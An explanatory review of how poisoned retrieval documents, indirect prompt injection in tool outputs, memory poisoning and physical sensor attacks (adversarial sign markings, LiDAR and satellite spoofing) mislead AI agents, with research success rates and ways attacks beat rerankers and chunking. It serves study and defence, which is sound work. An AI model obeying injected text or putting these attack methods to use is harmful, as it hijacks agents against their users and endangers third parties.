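# Poisoned documents, manipulated sensors and crafted tool outputs: how false input makes AI agents fail

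## What an agent reads and how false input makes it fail

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling software tools or steering a vehicle. Many agents run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. To do its work, an agent has to take in material that neither its developer nor its user produced, including documents it looks up, signals from cameras and other sensors, and results from its tools. Anyone who can alter this material can influence what the agent does next, and may be able to make it give a false answer, send a parcel to the wrong address or drive past a stop sign.

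These attacks usually work in some trials and fail in others, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches their goal. A trial is one run of an agent on one task under one attack.

### Where outside material enters the loop

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that a language-model agent runs. The developer writes a system prompt describing the agent's job and its tools, and the user adds a request. The surrounding software sends both to the model, which replies with either a final answer or the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. If the model names a tool, the software runs it, appends the result to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The accumulated text, called the agent's context,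 is the only information the model receives about its task. An agent that steers a vehicle runs a similar loop, with sensor readings in place of tool results and movements in place of tool calls.

In an invented example, a courier company uses an agent to control a delivery cart and bring a parcel to a customer. The agent looks up the company's policy on leaving parcels unattended, watches the road through a camera, and queries the order database for the address and the customer's delivery note. It takes in outside material at each of these three points.

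The agent gets the policy through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The company has split its documents into passages and indexed them. When the agent needs a rule, a search picks the passages that look most relevant, and the software adds them to the context for the language model to use in its answer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that an attacker who gets a page into that collection can attack the agent without changing the model or the visible prompt.

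The camera outputs a set of numbers for each pixel. A perception model, trained on labelled images, turns these numbers into labels such as "pedestrian" or "closed gate", and the agent's route planner works from those labels.

The address and the delivery note are tool output, meaning whatever a tool returns to the agent. The database belongs to the company and works correctly, but one of its fields holds text that a customer typed. This mixture is common in other records too, such as an email where the mail service fills in the sender and a stranger writes the body. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that tool outputs typically go back into the context with no label showing how far to trust them. In principle, the developer's instructions outrank the operator's, the operator's outrank the user's, and text from the environment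 comes last. In practice, most agents treat text from the environment as highly trustworthy.

The routes overlap, since many agents retrieve documents by calling a search tool.

### Why a language model can take data for instructions

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. The developer's rules, the user's request and the customer's delivery note are all in that sequence, so if the note contains a command, the model may carry it out. Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for hiding instructions in material that the agent reads, instead of typing them to the agent as its user. If the agent carries out the injected instructions, it has been hijacked. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes hijacking as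 a new case of an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear line between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

Older software can separate instructions from data. A programmer can give a database a query with empty slots, and the database will treat whatever fills them as data, even if it looks like a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that a language model has no place to enforce such a rule, because it only predicts the next token. He expects that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection, the equivalent attack on databases.

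Developers put tags around each stretch of text to show whether it comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool, but these tags have only a weak effect on how the model treats the text. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, look for the cause in the first step of processing, where the model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A given word gets the same embedding in the developer's rules and in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer from context which text to obey and which to treat as data. They altered several small open models so that data tokens received a rotated embedding, and trained them without any examples of attacks. They then placed a stray command either among the instructions, where a model should obey it, or among the data, where it should not. The altered models scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than ordinary ones at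 telling the two cases apart. On one benchmark of injected instructions, however, the average attack success rate fell only from 45.6% to 28.1%. The shared embedding is probably one cause, but there must be others.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which source the model was attributing a piece of text to. They trained them on identical passages under different tags, so that the classes differed only in their tags. They then put an entire ordinary conversation about gardening under the user's tag. The classifiers still scored the passages that the model had written as its own reasoning at 85% reasoning on average and 2% user text, so the wording had outweighed the tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found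 the least confusion about the source to 70% where they found the most. David C's account therefore needs a small correction. Models do learn something like a distinction between sources, but they base it largely on how a text sounds, which an outsider controls.

An agent that ignored every instruction in a tool output would fail at some legitimate tasks. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, describes a website that asks the visitor to enter a code from their inbox; an agent that refuses cannot finish the job. The delivery cart has the same difficulty. It ought to follow a note asking the courier to use the side entrance, but not one asking the courier to redirect somebody else's parcel. Both notes are instructions from outside. They differ in whether the customer has the authority to ask, which the agent cannot determine from the grammar of the sentence.

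### Why a perception model can misread a scene

False input from the camera can make an agent fail even if it contains no instructions, because the weakness lies in how the image classifier learns. An image classifier is a function from pixel values to a fixed set of labels. Training fits this function to examples, and it learns patterns that separate the labels in those examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concludes that even a classifier with excellent test scores may not have learned the concepts behind the labels. An attacker can exploit images where the learned patterns lead to a different label than the concepts would.

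*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input x̃ that lies very close to a real one, x, but gets a different and wrong label. The distance ‖x − x̃‖ can be so small that a person can't tell the two pictures apart.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, contrary to their expectations, that tiny crafted changes to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. In their tests, a network stopped recognising cars that it had recognised before the changes. General fragility does not explain these errors, because a classifier of handwritten digits still got about half of them right under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. Crafted changes less than a tenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. Changes made for one network could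 also cause errors in others. Among six small digit classifiers, this happened between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair. An attacker who has a similar model may therefore not need access to the target model.

Szegedy and colleagues edited the pixels directly. An attacker standing beside the road can't do that, but has two other options. A physical adversarial example is a real object or marking that makes a perception model misread the scene. Sensor spoofing feeds the sensor a false signal, which makes it detect something that isn't there or miss something that is. The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists stop signs that classifiers misclassified as speed-limit signs and vehicles that swerved towards oncoming lanes.

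Attackers can also pass instructions to an agent through its camera if the model that processes the images can read text. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) warned in *Not what you've signed up for* that attackers could hide prompts in images once language models accepted image input.

### False facts, false instructions and the failures they cause

Choi and colleagues give an exact form to the difference between deceiving an agent about the facts and giving it orders. Let I stand for the instructions in the context, T for data the agent can rely on, such as the sender's address that a mail service supplies, and U for data that outsiders can write. The attacker adds some text A to U. In a successful injection of instructions, the model's output is close to what it would have been with A among the instructions:

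LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

The agent abandons the user's task for the attacker's. In a successful injection of data, the output is close to what it would have been with A among the trusted data:

LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I, T + A, U)

When an attacker injects false data instead of instructions, the agent carries on with the user's task but uses the attacker's names, numbers or addresses. Against the strongest defences that Choi and colleagues tested, injected instructions succeeded in under 1% of trials and injected data in up to 50%. Those defences look for commands, and forged data need not contain any. Many false facts don't even pose as trusted data, such as a wrong rule on a policy page.

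The two kinds of deception also affect the agent's actions differently. *SPA* (2026), a paper on secure agent design, separates control flow (which tools the agent calls, and in what order) from data flow (the values it passes to them). An injected instruction can add a call that the user never wanted, while a false fact may leave the sequence of calls correct but put a bad value in one of them.

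The delivery agent can fail through each route:

- **Document.** Somebody with editing rights replaces a policy page with one that allows couriers to leave medicines at the door without a signature. This is a poisoned document, one that an attacker has placed or altered so that a system which retrieves it gives a false answer or takes a wrong action. A customer who asks about the rule gets a wrong answer, and the cart leaves a box of medicine on a doorstep.
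- **Camera.** A marking on a closed gate leads the perception model to label it as open road, and the cart drives into it. The model has missed an object. With a false signal it might instead have reported an obstacle on an empty street.
- **Order database.** A customer's delivery note contains a command addressed to the agent, which then changes the address on a stranger's order. The cart's own delivery may still go as planned.

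Xu and colleagues stress that a wrong or leaked answer becomes an unsafe action as soon as something acts on it. *RAISED* sensibly counts a run as successful only if the agent leaves the world in a state that fulfils the request, regardless of what the agent reports in its final message.

False input can also stall an agent. A delivery cart that waits for a nonexistent obstacle to move harms nobody, but it doesn't make its delivery. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models from 2024 for both stalling and false belief. They put false passages among the search results in one test, and in the other they planted fake papers with circular references in a citation network. With half of the passages false, GPT-4o reached a wrong verdict in 58% of the trials in which it gave one, compared with 4.7% when the results were clean. It ended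 up in the fake papers in 95% of trials. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures were 36% and 25%. Zhan and colleagues conclude that a model's resistance to one attack is almost useless for predicting its resistance to the other. Their headline figures only weakly support this claim, because Llama 3 hardly used the tools it needed to reach the fake papers, and among the other four models the most resistant was the same in both tests, as was the least resistant.

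### What the attacker controls and knows

Choi and colleagues assume an attacker with very little power, as most work on indirect prompt injection does. The attacker can post a review, send an email or comment on a file that the agent will later read, but cannot change the system prompt, the user's request or the agent's software, and the tools are trustworthy. An attacker has equivalent access to a camera if they can place something in its field of view. Zhan and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who can change what a tool returns. An attacker who supplies the tool itself can also use its name and description, which usually enter the context before the agent has called anything, as *SPA* notes.

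An attacker's knowledge of a model varies independently of their access. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and design, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. White-box tests show how severe attacks could get, while black-box tests are closer to an ordinary outsider's position. Even tests without access to the model's internals can overstate an attacker's chances. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which contestants saw the agent's whole conversation beforehand and knew the exact action they had to trigger, so it treats the results as an upper bound for a single turn. However, detailed knowledge of the target may matter less than one would expect.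 CAISI found that attacks its testers had developed in one simulated workplace of AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, also worked in the other three.

These attacks happen after training and leave the model unchanged. Training-data poisoning, despite the confusingly similar name, is a different attack, in which the attacker inserts or alters examples the model learns from and so changes the model itself. The damage is then present wherever the model is used, though it may have no effect until some trigger appears. A poisoned document works only when a system retrieves it, so if the courier company deletes the false policy page, the next delivery follows the real rule. Agents with long-term memory are an exception. Chu describes how such an agent can store planted text in one session and act on it weeks later, after the original page is gone.

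### Early history

NIST traces this family of attacks back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and to two papers from 2004 that showed how to get past simple spam filters. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", and a separate group under Biggio independently found an effective way to construct them. Image recognition then became the field's main testing ground. The term "prompt injection", for attacks on language models, dates from 2022, and at first people pictured a user typing something hostile into a chatbot. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues named indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text arrives in material the application retrieves. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools, and argued that processing retrieved text is comparable to running a stranger's code. The likely harms they listed included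 data theft, fraud, false summaries and messages that spread themselves from one email assistant to the next.

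## Poisoned documents in retrieval systems

An agent that works from a document collection reads only the handful of passages that a search retrieves for each question. To mislead the language model, a poisoned document must therefore be retrieved and then influence the answer more than any legitimate passages retrieved with it.

### From a document collection to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into short passages, or chunks, because whole documents are too long to compare precisely and only a few would fit into the model's context. Chunk sizes vary a lot. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested chunks of 128 to 512 characters, the smallest of which hold about a sentence. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) used chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, which run to several paragraphs.

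An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Its training gives texts on similar subjects vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too, and compares it with the vector of each chunk. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ × ‖c‖)

Here q is the question's vector and c is the chunk's. To get q · c, the software multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

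Suppose that the courier company's vectors had only two numbers each. The delivery agent asks whether it may leave medicine at the door, and this question has the vector (3, 4), with a length of 5. The collection holds four passages, one of them poisoned:

| Passage | Vector c | q · c | ‖c‖ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rule on medicines (poisoned) | (5, 12) | 63 | 13 | 0.97 |
| Real rule on medicines | (4, 3) | 24 | 5 | 0.96 |
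| General rule on unattended parcels | (12, 5) | 56 | 13 | 0.86 |
| Depot opening hours | (15, −8) | 13 | 17 | 0.15 |

The search returns the k passages with the highest scores. With k = 2, the agent reads the false rule and the real one. The formula measures closeness of subject, not truth. Some systems rank by q · c without dividing by the lengths. In this example, the real rule would then drop to third place, and an agent reading two passages would not see it.

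Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the question and a passage together and gives the pair a new score. This is too slow for a whole collection, so the embedding search first draws up a list of candidates and the reranker keeps the best few. The language model then answers from those. In a notation adapted from Nie and colleagues, the whole pipeline is

answer = LLM(q, TopM(TopK(C)))

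where C is the full set of chunks, TopK keeps the k chunks closest to the question, and TopM keeps the m of those that the reranker scores highest.

### The two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a poisoned passage must meet. Under the retrieval condition, the search must return the passage. Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues checked the generation condition with the poisoned passage as the only text in the context. This is easier than in normal use, where the model usually sees other passages too and the attack works only if the model follows the poisoned one over them.

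They also tested passages that met only one of the conditions. Passages designed only to be retrieved filled nearly all the search results but changed just 1% to 6% of the answers. Text optimised only to force an answer from the model was never retrieved, and its success rate was 1% to 2%.

Whether a passage meets the retrieval condition depends on the search method and on how close the passage is to the question compared with everything else in the collection. Pereira and colleagues tested 432 configurations, covering every combination of two question sets, three search methods, three values of k, two language models and several other settings. Keyword search let through the most poison. Compared with it, embedding search lowered the chance that a poisoned passage appeared in the results by about 4 percentage points, and a search that follows links between related documents lowered it by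 17. Raising k from 2 to 5 increased the chance by 9 points, since a longer list has room for more passages. A poisoned passage also takes a place that an unpoisoned one could have had, so *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures the loss of unpoisoned evidence from the search results separately from how the model uses those results.

Whether the generation condition is met depends on the rest of the context and on the model. In the same 432 configurations, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the attacker's answer about 17 percentage points more often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout. It also declined to answer less often, which probably explains part of the difference. Some models disregard a passage that contradicts what they learned in training, so a false claim about a famous fact may fail where one about a courier company's rules would succeed,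 because the model has no prior knowledge of those rules.

Genuine passages can also help the attacker. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) describes a case it calls split knowledge, in which the injected passage leads to the false answer only in combination with a genuine passage from the collection.

### The PoisonedRAG experiment

Zou and colleagues used three public question sets, each with its own document collection. Natural Questions came with 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia. HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, came with 5.2 million, also from Wikipedia, and MS MARCO came with 8.8 million from the web. They drew 100 questions from each set, all with short factual answers, and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They added five poisoned passages per question to the collection. The search returned five passages, and they counted the attack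 as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply.

With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the attack success rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. Across eight models it ranged from 88% to 99%. The attacker in these trials could not see the collection, query the language model or examine the search model. Giving the attacker full knowledge of the search model made little difference to the success rate on average, and in some cases lowered it.

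These figures show that a few passages among millions can be enough for an attack to succeed. They are much weaker evidence of whether a model favors a false passage over a true one, because nearly all the passages the models received were poisoned. The attacker supplied five passages per question and the search returned five. Poisoned passages filled 96% of the places on Natural Questions, all of them on HotpotQA and 89% on MS MARCO. A model that relies on its sources, as developers intend, will nearly always give the wrong answer under those conditions.

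### What weakens the effect

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that PoisonedRAG works only when the poisoned passages in the search results outnumber those with the correct answer. Later measurements support a weaker claim, that the attack succeeds less often with fewer poisoned passages. When Dahal and Xiong repeated it on 100 HotpotQA questions with the small model Llama 3 8B, five poisoned passages per question put the wrong answer into 96 replies, and one poisoned passage put it into 60.

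*ToxicRAG* (2026) reports that PoisonedRAG, also with one passage per question, succeeded in 22% to 46% of trials across four small models and three question sets. At least one injected passage reached the top five for 88% to 100% of the questions, so most of the failures seem to have happened at the generation stage. Some may have been retrieval failures, because the count included injected passages aimed at a different question.

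Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), separates the two conditions most clearly. The system it tested answered 150 questions about British building regulations using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much newer model than those in the original experiment. One poisoned passage per question was enough for the search to return poisoned text every time. Even so, the success rate kept rising as the number of poisoned passages went from one to three to five, and at five the attack succeeded on only 33 of the 150 questions. The model's context had room for 20 passages instead of five, so the poisoned passages appeared alongside others. The scoring was also strict, counting an attack as successful only if the reply gave the attacker's value and left out the correct one in at least two of three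 runs.

An extra honest source helps in the same way. When Pereira and colleagues gave the system a second, clean copy of its document collection, the attack success rate fell by about 4 percentage points. Poisoning the second copy too raised the rate by 6 points, more than cancelling the benefit. Some defences vote across passages or look for suspicious agreement among them, but honest passages also agree with each other. The detector in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raised a false alarm in 39% of trials where several honest passages supported the same answer.

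#### Larger collections

The thesis by He also cites a reproduction of PoisonedRAG that J. Lin carried out for a 2026 graduation project at Jinan University in China. Lin found that the attack became less successful as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. At first sight, this seems to conflict with success rates above 90% in collections of millions.

The two results are compatible if protection depends on the number of honest passages close to the question rather than the size of the collection. The courier company could add a thousand pages about depot opening hours, and the false rule would still rank first. If it added a safety leaflet and a training page on medicines, both with a cosine of 0.98, the false rule would drop to third and an agent reading two passages would not see it. A collection that grows from tens of documents to a thousand may well gain such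 closely related passages. Most of Wikipedia is unrelated to any given question, so five tailored passages can still take the top five places.

This explanation is plausible but untested. *ToxicRAG* comes closest to testing it. It kept the relevant unpoisoned passages fixed and added random ones, growing the collection from 1,000 to 100,000 passages. Its own attack's success varied less with collection size than an older attack's did, so size alone may matter for some attacks and not others. Each result came from a single run on 100 questions. A student project and one such experiment are limited evidence, and He did not run the attacks on a larger collection.

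Whether an attack works also depends on the kind of text in the collection. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports attacks in which the poisoned documents had to come up for the target question but stay out of most unrelated searches, to avoid notice. In a general encyclopaedia, documents full of computer-security terms came up for the target question every time, but also for many harmless ones. In a collection of security discussions, they blended in, but searches for the target question missed them more than half the time. Only 3 of 50 attempts met both requirements.

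#### Rerankers and chunking

A reranker can remove many poisoned documents even if it wasn't designed to. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two rerankers on ordinary documents, with no examples of attacks. On Natural Questions, the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 72.6% to 34.8% with one and 31.6% with the other. Their explanation is that an embedding search compares separately computed vectors for the question and the passage, whereas a reranker processes the two together and can give incoherent text a lower score.

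The protection worked much better against passages containing commands to the model, whose success rate fell from 67% to under 5%. The success rate of passages that stated the falsehood in ordinary prose started at 37% and fell only to between 28% and 30%. A reranker ranks text higher when it answers the question, and this includes a well-written false policy page.

When Nie and colleagues added both chunking and a reranker, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell more steeply, from 84–93% to 12–17% across six models and three question sets. Chunking can split a poisoned passage so that neither half meets both conditions. With chunks of 128 characters, the best chunk of a typical PoisonedRAG document was only 32% as similar to the question as the whole document was. Pereira and colleagues found that chunk size made almost no difference, probably because even their smaller chunks could hold a complete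 poisoned passage.

Chunking and reranking gave little protection against an attack designed for them. Nie and colleagues revised the attack to account for both, and it succeeded 89% to 96% of the time in the full pipeline. The rate dropped to between 70% and 77% in the setting least favourable to the attacker, where the chunks were tiny and the embedding model had read the whole document before the software divided it. The attacker was well equipped, with a stand-in for the target's reranker to practise on. The low figures for PoisonedRAG therefore show how an old attack performs against a pipeline it was not designed for.

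#### Newer models

Better language models have not clearly helped. Without a reranker, PoisonedRAG succeeded in 85% to 89% of Nie and colleagues' trials with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max, compared with 86% to 93% for the much older Vicuna and Llama 2. He measured a far lower rate of 22% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but the longer context, different documents and strict scoring alone could explain the difference. None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026, so it is still unclear whether those models resist the attack better.

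### Knowledge graphs and stored memory

Some systems search a knowledge graph as well as passages. To build the graph, a language model reads each chunk, lists the things it mentions and records how they are related. The graph for the courier company might link "medicines" to "signature" by the relation "requires". Many questions can depend on one such relation, so a single false relation could make the answers to all of them wrong.

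With the same number of injected passages, poison aimed at the graph succeeded on 22 of 150 questions, against 33 for poison aimed at the text. Before running the attacks, He had registered a prediction that the graph would be the easier target. But the graph did weaken one of He's defences, in which the software withheld the text of any document that was not on an approved list. The descriptions in the graph carried no record of which document they came from, so wording from a withheld document could still reach the model through them. He tested this with a genuine but unlisted amendment to the regulations, and its wording got through in 14 of 16 cases. To keep a document out of such a system, the operator has to block it before the software builds the graph.

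An agent's stored memory has a similar weakness. Many agents write notes about finished tasks and search them when a new task looks similar. Xu and colleagues describe several attacks that plant records in this memory, where the records can affect later searches, plans and actions. For example, the delivery agent might have a note that a certain customer accepts medicines without a signature. If that note is false, it can mislead the agent on later deliveries without another attack.

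Because of this persistence, a poisoned document can mislead everyone who asks a matching question, whereas a single bad answer affects one user and may end with the conversation. Deleting the document stops this, but a graph or memory built from it may remain, because the system has stored its own reworded copy of the content. An operator who finds the bad page still has to find out what the system derived from it. Like any other passage, an old note affects an answer only if the search returns it and the model follows it over the rest of the context.

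### How realistic the experiments are

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) observed in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that researchers had proposed many poisoning strategies without thoroughly assessing the threat they posed in practice.

All of them assume that the attacker can add documents, so their success rates don't measure how hard that is. The assumption is realistic for systems that search the open web, since anyone can put up a page. Zou and colleagues also cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. When an assistant searches a mailbox, anyone who sends an email adds to its collection. Outside text got in this way in EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. To change a courier company's policy pages, however, an attacker would need to be an employee or to have taken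 over an employee's account, and a person with that access could do plenty of damage without the agent.

Test collections can also contain a higher share of poisoned passages than collections used in practice. The main experiments in *ToxicRAG* kept only the relevant unpoisoned passages for 100 questions and added 100 poisoned ones. On Natural Questions, poisoned passages made up almost half of the search results.

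The second assumption is that the attacker knows the question. PoisonedRAG and *ToxicRAG* both prepare passages for particular questions that they then ask. Real users phrase things in their own way, so an attacker's passages might not match what they ask. This matters less for some targets, since somebody who wants to corrupt the rule on medicines can guess roughly what a delivery agent will look up. Researchers have also moved beyond fixed questions. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 31 aim at unknown future questions or at extracting unknown contents of the collection, but only 2 of 56 defence papers and 1 of 15 evaluation papers deal mainly with such attacks. Good results on a known list of questions may therefore be weak evidence that a defence will work on the questions users ask.

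The third assumption concerns scoring. Zou and colleagues used substring matching, which counts a success whenever the attacker's answer appears in the reply. A reply such as "one source allows it, but the official rule requires a signature" would count. When they checked the method against their own reading of the replies, the results differed by at most 8 percentage points, usually because the automatic count was too high. That check is sound for their experiment but doesn't carry over to others, because their models' input was almost entirely poisoned text, which made the models unlikely to mention the false answer and then reject it.

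Substring matching overcounts successful attacks most when poisoned passages compete with honest ones, as they do in most real systems. With a single poisoned passage, 60 of 100 HotpotQA replies contained the false answer, but the language model that Dahal and Xiong used as a judge found that only 35 endorsed it, and rated 9 of the 100 too unclear to call. On Natural Questions, 64 replies contained the false answer and 42 endorsed it. Dahal and Xiong also read 20 replies that substring matching newly counted as successes after they switched on a defence. In 14 of them, the model had mentioned the false answer to question or reject it.

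Automatic scoring can also err in the other direction. In three cases, He planted notices of an invented amendment to the building regulations, and the system repeated the false claim in all 18 replies. The scoring marked many of these replies as correct because they still contained the correct measurement, even though they also included the invented amendment.

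## Manipulated camera, LiDAR and position signals

A vehicle's software gets new sensor readings many times a second, so a false reading may be gone before it has any effect. A false reading also has to pass through several stages of processing before the vehicle brakes or turns, and each stage can weaken or amplify the error.

### From the sensor to the brakes

Self-driving cars, ground robots and drones share a basic design, which Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks. Cameras record images. LiDAR measures distances by timing the reflections of its laser pulses, which produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Object detection turns each set of readings, or frame, into boxes with labels such as "car" or "pedestrian". Tracking links the boxes from frame to frame to give each object a path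 and a speed. Prediction extends those paths into the near future, planning picks a course that avoids them, and control turns the course into steering and braking. Meanwhile, localisation works out the vehicle's position from satellite signals, motion sensors and often a map.

Suppose an attacker wants the courier company's delivery cart, which has all of these stages, to stop for a van that isn't there. The false signal may fail at the first stage because it doesn't look enough like a van. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that simply replaying earlier LiDAR attacks against Apollo, Baidu's driving software, produced no false obstacles. The false signals covered a much narrower angle and had far fewer points than a real car about 7 metres away. Later attacks got past this stage.

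Tracking removes many brief errors. If the false van appears in one frame and is gone in the next, the tracker will probably drop it. Trackers also tolerate an occasional miss, so an attacker who wants to hide a real object usually has to hide it in many frames in a row. But once the tracker has accepted the false van, this tolerance helps the attacker, because the van stays on the list through frames in which the false signal fails.

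Prediction can turn a small error into a large one. If the tracker has the van's direction slightly wrong, the predicted position a few seconds later may be in the cart's path. But Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite an experiment in which sustaining a prediction error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one. Real driving software also has safeguards that research models often lack. Apollo, for example, smooths an object's recorded path before predicting where it will go, and may make no prediction for an object that hardly moves. One published attack made a parked car seem about to pull out, but according to the survey, Apollo would not have made a prediction for that car.

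The planner reacts only to objects that affect the cart's path. A fake van on a side street has no effect, so the attacker has to make it appear close and directly ahead. Nearby objects are the hardest to fake because they return more LiDAR points and fill more of the camera image. The effect of other errors depends on the situation. For example, a cart that misses a stop sign at an empty junction breaks a traffic rule but doesn't cause a collision.

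### Markings, laser light and satellite signals

Attacks on cameras mostly use physical adversarial examples, such as stickers on a road sign or a poster covering the whole sign. In another survey titled *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles. An attack can make the perception model miss a real object, report one that doesn't exist, mislabel an object or misjudge where a lane runs. Attackers often don't need to know the car's own perception model, because markings designed on one model can work on another. The main weakness of camera attacks is that a printed marking stays the same while the camera's view of it changes with distance, angle and light.

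LiDAR can be spoofed because it detects reflected light, and an attacker's laser can produce light that the sensor registers as a reflection. The attacker can add false points, which may look like an obstacle, or disrupt the real returns so that the sensor misses an object. Many newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses or check that a returning pulse is one of their own. These features also block some attacks, although manufacturers added them to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other.

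A satellite receiver calculates its position from signals that several satellites broadcast, and forged signals can make it report a false position. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, attackers can often control the false position only to within metres, whereas a self-driving car needs to know which lane it is in. Cars also combine the satellite position with data from motion sensors, LiDAR and cameras, which limits how far a false signal can shift the final estimate. Their survey still cites one attack that caused off-road deviations despite this. Position errors can spread further than other errors because the vehicle uses its own position to place every object it detects. Attacks on LiDAR can also cause position errors, and *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports misleading a real robot about its position this way.

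### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled the sign reader of a commercial car in real driving conditions. To see how common this vulnerability is, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They presented their study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the computer security conference NDSS in 2025.

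They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a perception model. They designed each attack using two publicly available models, without access to the cars' software, and attached the printed markings to stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They drove the cars past the signs at 5 mph on an empty parking roof on sunny afternoons, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to respond to it. The cars displayed the unmarked signs every time.

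| Car | Sign | Attacks that worked | Keeps a sign in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, for an overall attack success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other models. Both successful attacks were on the same car, C2, so the low average understates how vulnerable that car is. One of them had a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%, which suggests that C2's stop sign recognition may be easier to fool than the research models were.

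Three runs are too few to show that a particular attack never works. If runs are independent, an attack that succeeds 37% of the time has about a one in four chance of failing three times in a row. But the 28 failed combinations failed in all 84 of their runs, so it would be very surprising if many of them had success rates that high.

#### Why memory helps

Wang and colleagues suspected that the way cars store what they have seen was part of the explanation. They showed a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. Object tracking typically keeps an object for less than three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its location.

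If a car like this recognises a stop sign just once, it stores and displays the sign, even if a marking hides it for most of the approach. An attack meant to hide the sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car could store it. The same design makes it easier to attack the car with a false sign, because a single misreading is enough to store one.

Suppose the approach contains m such moments, and the attack has the same chance x of fooling the model at each, independently of the rest. Then

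chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the attack hides a real sign only 3% of the time but creates a false one 97% of the time. Even with x = 0.9, hiding works only 59% of the time. An average over all frames does not show this difference. An attack that always works in one half of the approach and never in the other has an average success rate of 50%, but it would never hide a sign from such a car and would always create a false one.

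Wang and colleagues used a version of this formula that lets x vary with distance to recalculate the results of the three attacks on models the attacker knew fully. The attacks fooled the models in 57%, 87% and 48% of frames on average, but the estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 7%, 45% and 5%.

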